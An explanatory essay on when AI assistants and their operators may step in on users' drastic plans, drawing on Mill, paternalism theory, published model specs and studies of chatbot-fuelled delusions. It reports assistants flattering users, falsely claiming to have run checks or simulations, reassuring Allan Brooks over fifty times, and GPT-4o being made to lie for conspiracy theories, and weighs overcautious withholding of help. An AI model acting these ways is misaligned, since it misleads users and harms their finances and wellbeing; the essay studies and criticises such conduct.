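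Automated analysis protects privacy to some extent. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI analyzed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions for research on emotional use without anyone reading them. But that project only needed totals, and an intervention has to reach a particular user. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and step in directly. At the precision their tool achieved on random messages, about six in ten flagged messages would be false alarms, and a stranger would have read something private each time. That may be acceptable when someone's life is at risk, but it is much harder to justify for a bicycle trailer.

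The four judgments don't all need the same data, which allows a compromise. Weak support and model origin largely concern what the assistant told the user, so an operator could keep a short record of the assistant's unsupported claims. This record would mostly describe the product's errors and only incidentally the user's life. Commitment and near cost concern the user's plans, so a program could judge them from the current chat alone, when they matter, and then discard the result.

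In Helen's case this would work on day 8, when she mentions both the trailer and the $9,000, and the stored note about the patent search provides the remaining context. It would fail on days 9 and 10, because her request for a letter of resignation doesn't mention the trailer and the program would have no record of her plan to link the two. The operator would have one chance to reach her instead of three, but it would not keep a file on what its users intend to do with their jobs and savings.

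## Autonomy and the grounds for stepping in

Even a perfect detector would not settle whether an operator may act on what it finds. An office worker has the right to quit her job, and most adults would resent a company that tried to talk them out of resigning. Philosophers have long argued about when an outsider may step in anyway, and many start from John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge.

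### What Mill's bridge permits

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a traveler about to cross a bridge that a bystander knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn the traveler, Mill argues, the bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants and "he does not desire to fall into the river."

This permission applies only when the bystander knows of the danger, there is no time for a warning, and the traveler, like nearly everyone, does not want to fall into the water. If there is only a risk of harm, Mill thought that nobody but the traveler could judge whether his reason for crossing was good enough, so the bystander should warn him and let him go. He made exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thinking.

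An assistant that can act can send a message, so there is almost always time to warn the user. For most users, then, Mill's example supports only a warning. His exception for absorption could justify stronger intervention, but it is hard to limit. It might cover Micky Small, deep in the story of her past lives, but it might also cover a novelist close to a deadline or anyone newly in love, and Mill gave no test for telling them apart.

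His remarks on the sale of poisons are a better guide to what an assistant could do. He accepts a law requiring a warning label, because no buyer could want to be unaware that the bottle contains poison. He thinks requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would go too far, since it would make the poison expensive or impossible to get for people with a legitimate use. An assistant that admits it never looked up a figure is doing something like adding a label, while refusing to draft a resignation letter until the user has seen a career counselor would be like requiring a certificate.

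### One resignation and four kinds of paternalism

Without looking anything up, the assistant told the office worker with no savings that freelance work in her field was plentiful. She plans to resign at the end of next week and asks it for a resignation letter.

Paternalism means interfering with someone for that person's own good. The soft version permits this only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's rule that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is. A soft paternalist could ask the office worker whether she knows that the claim about freelance work had no source, and would write the resignation letter if she knows and still wants to resign.

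Hard paternalism permits interference even with an informed and voluntary choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with soft paternalism through the example of a traveler who is about to cross a damaged bridge and speaks only Japanese, so nobody there can warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he did. A hard paternalist would sometimes keep him from crossing even if he knew.

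In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defended some hard paternalism. He argued that Mill's appeal to good consequences creates only a presumption against interfering, and that valuing free choice can itself justify some restrictions, because they preserve a person's ability to run her own life. On this view, an assistant might keep arguing with the office worker after she has shown she understands the risk, because months of debt would leave her with fewer choices. But Dworkin also put the burden of proof on whoever interferes, and an assistant that has only a few hundred typed words about her life could hardly meet it.

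Alvin Goldman's *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991) concerns control over information. Courts often keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors would give them too much weight. An assistant could similarly leave out the story of a freelancer who tripled her income in a year. But the office worker can't object to an omission she never notices. An assistant that picked only discouraging facts would also be doing what the truthful flatterer in Chandra and colleagues' model does with encouraging ones. The assistant would do better to add the evidence she lacks and explain why.

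Colin Camerer, Samuel Issacharoff and colleagues proposed asymmetric paternalism in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). A measure is asymmetric if it greatly helps people who are making a mistake and does little or no harm to everyone else. The assistant could send the letter and ask in the same message how long her money would last without clients. Someone who has already worked that out can answer in ten seconds or ignore the question. Withholding the letter for a week would not qualify, because it would also delay users who had planned carefully.

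The categories overlap. Feinberg and Dworkin disagree about what justifies interference, Goldman describes a means of interfering, and the paper by Camerer and colleagues weighs its benefits against its harms. A question sent along with the letter is both soft and asymmetric paternalism, so it is the easiest intervention to defend.

### The argument for a brief check

The defense runs as follows:

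1. A choice that rests on a false belief is not fully voluntary.
2. The assistant supplied the belief or strengthened it.
3. A brief check leaves the choice with the user.
4. Therefore the check respects the user's autonomy.

False beliefs are too common for premise 1 to hold without a qualification. People accept jobs with wrong ideas about the commute, and nobody concludes that they were not free to accept. A false belief makes a choice less voluntary only if the person would change her mind on learning the truth. If the office worker is leaving because her manager shouts at her, and would leave even if freelance work were scarce, the assistant's error has not made her choice any less voluntary. This complication is easy to miss in Mill's bridge example because hardly anyone has a reason to want to be in the river. The office worker's request for a letter doesn't reveal her reasons, so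 the assistant has to ask about them.

Feinberg also treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, and thought that a dangerous choice has to be more voluntary than a trivial one before others must leave it alone. Confusion about next month's rent might therefore be a reason to interrupt someone, though the same degree of confusion about the price of a haircut is not.

Premise 2 answers a fair objection the office worker could raise, that her career is none of the assistant's business. The assistant became involved when it gave her a reason to resign, and its operator now has a duty to correct the claim. Without premise 2, the assistant could still offer advice, as Mill thought anyone may, but it would have less reason to press the point.

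Premise 3 is less obvious than it looks. A question can determine what a user decides even though it doesn't force her to do anything. People often follow a chatbot's advice, as the British trial found, and a user who trusts the assistant might drop a good plan just because it asked whether she was sure.

So leaving the choice with her requires more than not blocking it. The assistant should give its reason so that she can judge it, and should hand over the letter whatever she answers. It could say that it called freelance work plentiful without checking, and ask whether she has other reasons to think so. Asking "Are you sure?" three times would give her only the assistant's disapproval to consider.

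In 1994 Jeff Bezos told his boss at an investment firm that he wanted to leave and sell books on the internet. Bezos recalled in a 2010 speech at Princeton that his boss said the idea would be even better for someone who didn't already have a good job, and persuaded him to think about it for 48 hours. Bezos then left and founded Amazon. His boss's doubts delayed him by only two days because he remained free to leave. We are less likely to hear from people who gave up good ideas after similar conversations.

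### When the plan is a bet on the future

When a founder resigns because she believes her firm will succeed, nobody knows whether she is right, because a firm that doesn't exist yet can't be inspected the way an engineer inspects a bridge. Premise 1 then seems to make the assistant, or the company behind it, responsible for judging whether the firm will succeed.

Suppose a founder gives herself a 90 percent chance of success, though nine in ten firms of her type fail. An evaluator who knows only the failure rate can't tell whether she is badly overconfident or has advantages, such as three signed customers and ten years in the trade, that make the general rate a poor guide to her prospects.

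Her choice could be reasonable even if she accepted that her chance of success was 10 percent. If success would bring her $2 million and failure would cost her $50,000, the bet is worth 0.1 × $2,000,000 − 0.9 × $50,000, or $155,000 on average. Whether she can live with a 90 percent chance of losing $50,000 depends on her circumstances and her tolerance for risk. Bezos told early investors in Amazon that they would probably lose their money. A person who takes a bet like that knowing the odds has chosen voluntarily, even if it fails.

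Much of the difficulty disappears if premise 1 refers to unsupported assurances rather than false beliefs. If the assistant told the founder that she had a 90 percent chance and had no data behind the number, the number was baseless, even if her firm later thrives. The operator can withdraw it without predicting anything, because it only has to know what the assistant relied on. The founder's choice was less than fully informed because she mistook a guess for an estimate.

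This revision no longer covers the founder who has fooled herself without any help from the assistant, even though she may lose just as much money. The assistant can mention the failure rate to her once, as a friend might, and ask what makes her case different. If she finds her own answer convincing, the assistant has no special standing to keep arguing.

### Riskier choices and stronger evidence of capacity

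Doctors also have to decide when a person's choice should stand. They ask whether the patient has decision-making capacity, meaning that she can understand the relevant facts, see that they apply to her, reason about them and express a decision. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, in *Deciding for Others* (1989), defended a sliding scale, on which the patient must show capacity more clearly when her choice is likely to do her more harm. A patient who agrees to a safe, life-saving operation needs only a basic grasp of it, but her doctor should expect a much better grasp if she refuses.

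On this scale, a patient may have the capacity to accept an operation but, at the same time, lack the capacity to refuse it. Some critics find this absurd, since her mental abilities are the same whichever answer she gives. A more modest version of the scale avoids the problem by requiring the same abilities for both answers, but the doctor must be surer that she has them when a mistake would kill her.

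That version carries over fairly well to the two office workers. The assistant can write the letter for the one with six months' savings and ask her almost nothing. It might ask the other what she would do if no client paid her for three months. A short answer such as "My parents have said I can move back in" would be enough. If she replied that divine forces would cover the rent, as Hannah Madden allegedly came to believe about her debts, the assistant would have reason for concern.

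The standard objection to the scale is that it lets evaluators mistake a patient's disagreement with them for incapacity. Doctors rarely question the capacity of a patient who agrees with them. When a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, the doctor may think refusing is the most harmful choice available, while the patient thinks accepting is far worse. If the doctor's values determine how risky the choice is, the patients who least share those values will have to provide the most evidence of capacity. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, guards against this by providing that an unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity.

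An assistant would need a similar guard. It should measure harm by what the user wants from her life, so that a pay cut counts for little if she is leaving her job to get more sleep and accepts that she will earn less. The operator should also write the questions before it knows what a given user has decided. Staying in a job carries risks too, as Levitt's unhappy employees found, though few people would think to test a user's capacity when she decides to stay.

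A doctor who finds that a patient lacks capacity can turn to a relative or a court to make the decision. An assistant has no one to turn to for this, so the comparison with medicine fails at this last step. If an assistant doubts a user's capacity, it has grounds to ask more carefully, but no authority to decide for her.

### The case for staying out of it

A critic can accept that the checks would be polite and mostly accurate, and still want the assistant to write the letter without comment, because adults have a right to make their own mistakes. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, separates the practical worry that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the claim that it violates a right to autonomy whatever its results. Someone who quits, runs out of money and is back in an office at 31 has lost a year, but she spent it on her own plan and may have learned something about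 herself that no adviser could have told her.

The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism, counts this developmental value of choice among the strongest objections to his view. Another is that people are the best judges of their own interests. The office worker knows how she feels on Sunday nights and how her marriage is going, which the assistant can't learn from her request for a letter.

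The checks would also affect some people more than others. A man who leaves a bank for business school and a man who leaves it for a monastery may give up the same salary, but a model trained on what most people write is likely to classify the monastery as more unusual and question the future monk more. A detector that exempts only widely held beliefs, as Moore and colleagues' code for delusions does, would protect a Catholic who enters a seminary but not a member of a church with 300 followers. Relatives who only disapproved of converts and runaway wives have long called them unwell.

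Scale makes all of this worse, because a popular assistant applies the same judgment to everybody. Bezos's boss was advising one employee, and friends and relatives disagree with each other. Suppose a billion people use an assistant, one in a thousand mentions a drastic plan in a given week, and 2 percent of those give up a sound plan because of its doubts. That is 20,000 sound plans abandoned every week. OpenAI expresses a related worry about its own role in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a post about its public rules for its models. It says it doesn't train them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

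Finally, people who expect the assistant to object to reckless plans may stop checking their plans themselves. They can read its silence as approval. Someone whose reckless plan the assistant misses would then be more confident in it than if the assistant had never warned anyone.

### How far the replies go

The right to make one's own mistakes covers the decision to take a risk, but it is less clearly a reason not to tell someone about another person's error. The objection does succeed against an assistant that keeps arguing after the office worker has heard the correction.

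She is also the best judge of her Sunday nights, but she can't tell whether the assistant looked anything up. In its check, the assistant can therefore report what it did and ask about her life, rather than tell her what she needs.

The bias against odd-sounding plans is real, and an operator can reduce it by triggering checks based on where a claim came from rather than how odd the plan sounds. The future monk needs no correction if the assistant never told him anything false. An operator could also run otherwise identical conversations about entering a monastery and going to business school, and see whether the assistant asks more questions about the monastery. Some bias would remain, because someone still has to judge what counts as adequate support, and a model may find support more easily for familiar plans.

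Concern about one company's influence is also a reason against silence. The assistant that wrongly told this office worker that work was plentiful may have told thousands of others the same, so the company's product is already shaping their decisions. The company also has a stake in what its assistant says. Mill thought that people must be as free to recommend a course of action as to take it, but he was unsure whether this applied to advisers who profit from what they recommend. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't aim to hold people's attention, but also that it checks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly and hopes they will subscribe. When agreeing with people brings them back, there is reason for some suspicion if an operator claims to stay silent out of respect for them.

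The concern about dependence is harder to answer. An assistant could add that the absence of a warning isn't an endorsement, but most people would soon skip that sentence. Keeping the checks few and specific should help, because a user who sees that the assistant corrects only its own errors has less reason to take its silence as approval of her plan. Whether users would make that distinction is unknown.

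### Letting users choose in advance

Operators could answer several of these objections by asking users, before they bring up any plan, how firmly they want the assistant to challenge them. One user might choose to hear only about the assistant's own errors. Another might want a hard question before any large expense, and a third might ask the assistant to argue against every plan to quit a job. The assistant's authority to interfere then comes from the user. The monk and the banker can choose differently, and one company no longer decides what counts as prudent for a billion people.

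Homer's Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Some casinos have a similar but milder arrangement, in which gamblers can put themselves on a list of people the staff must turn away. Both arrangements depend on the person foreseeing the temptation, and many people who are drawn into a spiral don't foresee it. Small was outlining screenplays, so a settings page about grand beliefs would have seemed irrelevant to her.

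Most users would probably never open the page, so the company would still decide for them by setting the default. Users who did open it might choose badly. Tom Millar, who preferred the more flattering model, would presumably have turned down the challenges too.

The hardest case is a user who changes her mind. In January she asks the assistant to push back hard if she ever wants to quit her job without savings. In April, with her resignation letter half written, she tells it to stop pushing back. Both instructions are hers. She was calmer in January, but by April she may know much more about the job.

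Mill held that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. A setting that the user could never turn off would have a mild form of the same defect. One that takes a day to turn off would not, as long as she agreed to the delay when she chose it. For most people, a switch that works immediately is enough. The assistant could remind the user in April of what she asked for in January and why, and then do as she now says.

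No setting should stop the assistant from correcting its own false statements. A user may reasonably refuse advice about her career, but she can hardly want not to know that the assistant has told her something false, just as someone buying poison can hardly want not to know that it is poison. An operator that offered such a setting would be asking her to consent to being misled.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

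In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI promised "guiding—not deciding" on personal decisions. If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, for example, ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer", but should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons. The office worker would presumably get the same treatment, including a question about money, if she asked whether to quit. But she asked for a letter, so the rule doesn't obviously apply. A balanced list could also make things worse if it included the plentiful freelance work among the pros.

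The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the company's instructions by authority and puts as many as possible at the lowest level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". Context can override instructions at that level, as can explicit requests, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Three weeks of shared excitement about a business could weaken such an instruction in much the same way, even if the user never asked for a less critical assistant.

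Another rule in that version works against this. The assistant's own earlier messages have no authority and should not influence how it interprets higher-level principles. Under this rule, an assistant that has agreed with the office worker forty times is as free to disagree as it was at the start. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, chatbots fell far short of that ideal.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which OpenAI reorganized the Spec on 29 October 2026. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to the most relevant passage, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that privately decides what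 someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse." A user might regret an angry email on reflection, and when appropriate GPT "can surface these considerations and help the user reflect," but it must not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made.

Under this passage, GPT may bring up money with the office worker and should then write the letter. That is very close to soft paternalism, but "can" permits the model to step in without requiring it to, and "when appropriate" leaves the timing to the model. Mowshowitz complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to teach the model anything about difficult cases. The angry email seems open to that criticism, since an apology can usually repair the damage and the model had no part in causing the anger.

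The office worker's best protection in the new Spec may be its value of honesty, which Newsroom America describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. GPT did not look up the freelance market, so honesty requires it to tell her that, regardless of how it assesses her plan.

The new Spec also allows consent in advance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. Users can explicitly ask GPT to take a particular side, but it should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. GPT could therefore cheer the office worker on if she asked, but it should not do so just because she is enthusiastic. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

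Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's new constitution* explains that specific rules can be "applied poorly in unanticipated situations", so the company reserves its "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviors. The constitution itself, published in January 2026, asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term well-being. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean toward their autonomy.

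For the office worker, this again suggests that Claude should briefly express concern and then provide the letter. The case for respecting her autonomy is weaker if her roommate will have to cover the rent, because the risk is then no longer hers alone. Claude would have to judge how much that matters, and its judgment might produce more sensible results than a fixed rule. But Anthropic concedes that rules can make a model's behavior more predictable, and users need that predictability if they want to choose in advance how firmly an assistant will challenge them.

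## Reality-check prompts

The rules published by OpenAI and Anthropic allow an assistant to raise a concern before it helps with a drastic step. It can do so with a reality-check prompt, which points the user to evidence outside the conversation. These prompts can take four forms.

### Four kinds of reality check

Suppose an electrician named Oscar has invented a coating that he believes makes solar panels produce 40 percent more power. He is about to put his $40,000 savings into a company to sell it. The assistant has praised the idea for weeks, and it once falsely told him that it had run a simulation that confirmed the figure.

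| Kind | What the assistant could write to Oscar |
|---|---|
| Retraction | "I told you that I had simulated the coating and confirmed the 40 percent. I ran no simulation, so my confirmation was worth nothing." |
| Question | "What measurement would convince you that the coating doesn't work? Would you stop if a coated panel and a plain one gave the same readings for a week?" |
| Outside test | "Could you pay a solar testing lab to measure one panel before and after you coat it?" |
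| Smaller step | "You could rent a workshop for a month and sell ten coated panels before you buy the machine." |

The assistant can retract the figure without knowing whether the coating works, but only because it endorsed the figure itself. The retraction counts as a reality check because Oscar learns from it that evidence he was relying on from the chat doesn't exist, so he has to look elsewhere.

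A reality-check question works wherever the belief came from, and it works best when asked before the evidence comes in. When Micky Small found no bench at the first meeting place, ChatGPT explained away the missing bench. If it had asked her the day before what a missing bench would mean, she would have found the excuse harder to accept. If Oscar replies that no measurement could change his mind, the assistant has at least learned that more questions won't help him.

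Only an outside test or a smaller step produces new evidence. The tester can be a laboratory, a customer who would have to pay, or a chatbot that has seen none of the conversation. But tests take time and sometimes money, and experts often ignore strangers who write to them about discoveries.

A user can agree to a smaller first step without doubting the plan. Oscar can be certain about his coating and still agree to sell ten panels before he equips a factory, so this suggestion suits a user who would resent a challenge. It is less useful for someone about to resign, because few people can leave a job gradually.

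The assistant can combine these messages, but it should put the retraction first, because Oscar has more reason to pay a lab once he knows that nobody has tested the coating.

### Allan Brooks asked more than fifty times

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over three weeks in May 2025 and repeatedly asked for a reality check on his own initiative. He gave his full chat history to the New York Times, where Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed the episode in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). Steven Adler later analyzed the transcripts.

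Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began with a question about pi, and the chatbot was soon telling him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. Brooks objected that he hadn't even graduated from high school. This was a good reason for doubt, but he recalled to NPR that ChatGPT treated it as a reason for confidence, answering that it was probably why the discovery suited someone like him, since he had a unique perspective.

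The chatbot then told him that his mathematics could break encryption, and he began contacting government authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them. Hill and Freedman found that he asked ChatGPT for some kind of reality check more than 50 times, or over twice a day, and it reassured him each time.

Evidence from outside the chat ended the episode. None of the authorities replied, which made Brooks less certain. He then took the claims to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which eventually told him they weren't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it said that none of it was real. Brooks told NPR that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards and felt deeply ashamed, and he is now in therapy. A retraction after three weeks can be a severe shock, which is a reason to retract early and to make sure the user has someone to talk to.

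The fifty reassurances were almost worthless as evidence because ChatGPT would have given them whether or not Brooks was right. Suppose it would have reassured him 99 times in 100 if his mathematics was sound and 98 times in 100 if it was nonsense. By Bayes' rule, each reassurance multiplies the odds that he is right by 99/98, or about 1.01, and fifty multiply them by about 1.7. Even 1.7 is too high, because the calculation treats each reply as a new judgment when each one built on the replies before it. But if Brooks took every reassurance for an honest opinion that multiplied his odds by 1.5, like a headline in Chandra and colleagues' model, fifty would have multiplied his estimate of the odds by more than 600 million.

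Suppose that a chatbot with no conversation history rejects 80 percent of worthless discoveries and 20 percent of sound ones. A single rejection divides the odds that his discovery is sound by four, which outweighs all fifty reassurances.

Hill and Freedman also tested whether another company's model would have done better than ChatGPT. They had Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash take over the conversation at several points, and both continued much as ChatGPT had. So Gemini probably helped Brooks mainly because it hadn't been part of the three-week conversation, which is consistent with the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied.

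The choice of model matters too. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a study in which researchers at City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tested did not. So Gemini, which freed Brooks from his delusion, could have drawn someone into one if they had talked to it for longer.

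An assistant that has agreed with a user for weeks should therefore not be the one to answer when he asks whether he is deluded. The operator could send a neutral statement of his claim to a copy of the model that has seen none of the conversation, and show him its answer unedited. According to Nolan, Adler suggests a simpler step, which is to nudge users to end long chats and start new ones. That only works with memory switched off. A fresh copy also knows nothing about the user, so it might judge Brooks's mathematics correctly and miss that he was in distress. The operator still needs the full history to judge how a user is doing, even if that history makes his claim harder to judge.

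Reading someone else's story can also help a user test their own beliefs. A man in upstate New York, whom NPR calls James, thought ChatGPT was alive and had spent $900 on a computer setup to rescue it from OpenAI. He still believed this when he came across the New York Times article about Brooks, and a few paragraphs in, he recognized himself. Nobody had argued with him, and he could see the pattern in another man's case before he had to defend his own. An assistant could describe how such episodes usually go and ask the user how their own situation differs.

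### A self-test for supposed discoveries

In September 2025, a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, published a reality check that people can carry out themselves. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by eggsyntax, starts with a list of signs that the reader may have been fooled. One is a long discussion in which a model confirms the breakthrough, and another is a model that treats the reader's doubts as proof that the breakthrough is valid. The test has three steps:

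1. Give a written summary of the idea to a leading model that has never discussed it, ideally from a new account and otherwise with memory and personalization off. Decide beforehand how much weight its answer will get.
2. State a specific hypothesis that could turn out false, record publicly what it predicts, and run an experiment to test it.
3. If the idea survives, write the shortest and clearest version possible and politely ask other people for feedback.

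The post supplies a prompt for the first step. With it, the user asks the model for a critical analysis and the probabilities of several competing explanations, and mentions that some people have been fooled into thinking they are doing novel research. The user also asks for an email to "the author" without revealing that they are the author, because models tend to validate work that users present as their own.

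A reader who gets a critical answer will want to show it to the original chatbot. eggsyntax's most useful instruction is to avoid this, because a chatbot that has fooled someone once can probably convince them that the criticism is wrong. The new model can also start flattering the reader once a long discussion has made clear what they hope to hear.

In the comments, one reader objected that people should engage with a model's arguments instead of deciding in advance how much weight to give its answer. eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled have already had plenty of feedback on the details, and that without some commitment they can easily dismiss an answer they don't like. eggsyntax also mentioned a plan to drop Gemini from the recommended models because it flattered users too readily even with the prompt.

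Another commenter had read the post while working on a project that matched its list. The commenter felt "crushed and humiliated", then half-decided that the post didn't apply, because the AI had only helped to organize the reasoning, and kept working. A written warning leaves users to judge whether it applies to them, which people in a spiral do badly. An assistant can instead point to the message in which it claimed to have run a simulation, and Oscar would find it hard to argue that this didn't apply to him.

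Charlie Steiner, a physicist commenting in the same thread, objected that the procedure could raise false alarms. He argued that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and that such strict rules could seem like a way to win an argument. Models have also improved a great deal since the post appeared, so a real discovery made with their help is less far-fetched, and a fresh model is better at judging one. Nobody has tested in a trial how often the procedure gives the right answer. Its advantage for someone like Oscar, who is about to spend $40,000, is that the first step takes only minutes.

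### Acknowledging distress without endorsing the belief

Some users are too frightened or elated to carry out a test. Clinicians who treat people with delusions usually respond to the feeling, which is real, without arguing or agreeing with the belief, and wait to examine the belief until the person trusts them enough. If Oscar writes that he hasn't slept because a solar company is following him, an assistant can reply that this sounds frightening and that he must be exhausted, but it shouldn't say that the company has good reason to follow him.

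Blunt contradiction can backfire because the person may feel humiliated and stop confiding. Someone with paranoid beliefs may decide that the skeptic is part of the plot. A chatbot's user can also switch to a more agreeable model, as Tom Millar did. Mental health experts interviewed for 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* advise friends and relatives to respond with careful compassion, which they describe as the hardest and most essential part of the approach.

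OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a user who enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that he can drive all day and all night, because he realized he was invincible after two nights without sleep. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger, or might take the message as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. The company was working on an update to GPT-5 so that the model would explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest before any action.

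This response doesn't depend on convincing the driver that he isn't invincible. He can sleep first without giving up his belief and drive tomorrow if he still wants to, and a night's sleep may itself weaken the belief. Timing is a weakness, because OpenAI admitted in the same post that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, and a man on his third day without sleep may well be far into a long one.

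Models can also follow only the first half of the clinical rule. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants graded conversations between chatbots and simulated users. One noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's false claims but often opened with a short statement that seemed to validate them. Another saw GPT-5 redirect the user and reinforce the delusion in the same sentence. An operator could check such openings by asking whether each sentence would still be true if the belief were false. For example, "You must be exhausted" could still be true, but "You've noticed something most people miss" would not be.

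### Dialogues that weaken conspiracy beliefs

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can talk people out of false beliefs comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the specific evidence each participant had given in the treatment group, and discussed an unrelated topic with the control group.

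Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months and found no significant rebound. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes another study, with 955 participants, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief whether or not people recognized it as an AI.

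The same three researchers then tested which parts of the treatment are necessary. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), they changed one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| First experiment: standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
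| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| Second experiment: standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| A single message written for that participant | 11.8 |
| Dialogue about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Of the changes tested, only removing the facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so shorter replies or a debate might still help or harm a little. A single tailored message kept about 79 percent of the effect, though the true figure could be as low as 58 percent. This is encouraging for an assistant that may get only one more reply before the user leaves. The findings suggest using that reply for specific evidence, such as the results of a patent search, rather than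 a story about someone who lost everything.

In the debate study, announcing an argument did no detectable harm among ordinary survey participants. These participants held a conspiracy belief but were not in a psychotic episode, so clinicians still have reason to avoid confronting a man who hasn't slept for two nights.

Several differences limit how far the results apply to Oscar. A model can draw on everything scholars and journalists have written about the moon landing and the September 11 attacks, but nobody has written about his coating. The participants also talked to a model that had no history of agreeing with them. And their beliefs were often social as well as factual. Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, cautions in Nautilus' *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed* that a "functional belief" can tie people to their community. The treatment still reduced belief by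 about 7 points among people who said most of those close to them shared the theory. A belief that makes someone the savior of the world, as Brooks's did, may be harder to give up.

The drop in belief may also be too small to change what someone does. After the standard dialogue in the second experiment, average belief was 65.9 out of 100, down from 80.5. Fewer than a quarter of the people who started on the believing side of the scale ended on the other side. Suppose Oscar would gain $60,000 if his coating works and lose $40,000 if it doesn't. The investment makes money on average if his chance of success is above 40 percent, so he would go ahead at 66 percent as well as at 80. An assistant that has only made him somewhat less sure should still suggest that he start with ten panels.

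Questions can weaken beliefs without supplying facts. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* reports an experiment with people who rated their agreement with a conspiracy theory between 6 and 9 out of 10. A chatbot asked one group about their reasons for the belief and then about their reservations. Other groups reflected in writing on either their reasons or their reservations. Belief fell in every group, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the writing tasks did.

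But reflection also weakened ordinary beliefs, such as the idea that spicy food is good for the metabolism, by about as much. A question like "What would show that you're wrong?" can therefore discourage a founder with a sound plan as easily as one with a bad plan. Reflection also had no significant effect on the most conspiracy-minded participants, or on those who rated the accuracy of the belief as extremely important. Oscar would surely put himself in that last group. The assistant should use his answer to begin testing his belief, not to decide whether it is true.

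### When a chatbot created the belief

In the experiments above, people arrived with beliefs they had picked up elsewhere. Two studies from 2026 are closer to Oscar's situation, because a chatbot first led people to believe something false and then a chatbot corrected it.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In one condition, they instructed GPT-4o to argue for the theory and allowed it to lie. With a version stripped of its safeguards, average belief rose by 13.6 points. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then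 fell by 15.4.

One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behavior started at 49 percent. GPT-4o raised it to 99 percent with invented evidence, and it fell to 10 percent after the correction.

So people can give up a belief that a chatbot has just given them. But these beliefs were minutes old, and no one had told a spouse about them or hired a developer because of them. The researchers also told participants that they had been deceived. An operator could do the same with an explicit retraction, but not with a vague request to "double-check." Because every misled participant received both the announcement and the rebuttal, the study can't separate their effects. The second conversation also started fresh, so the chatbot that had made the false claims didn't have to retract them.

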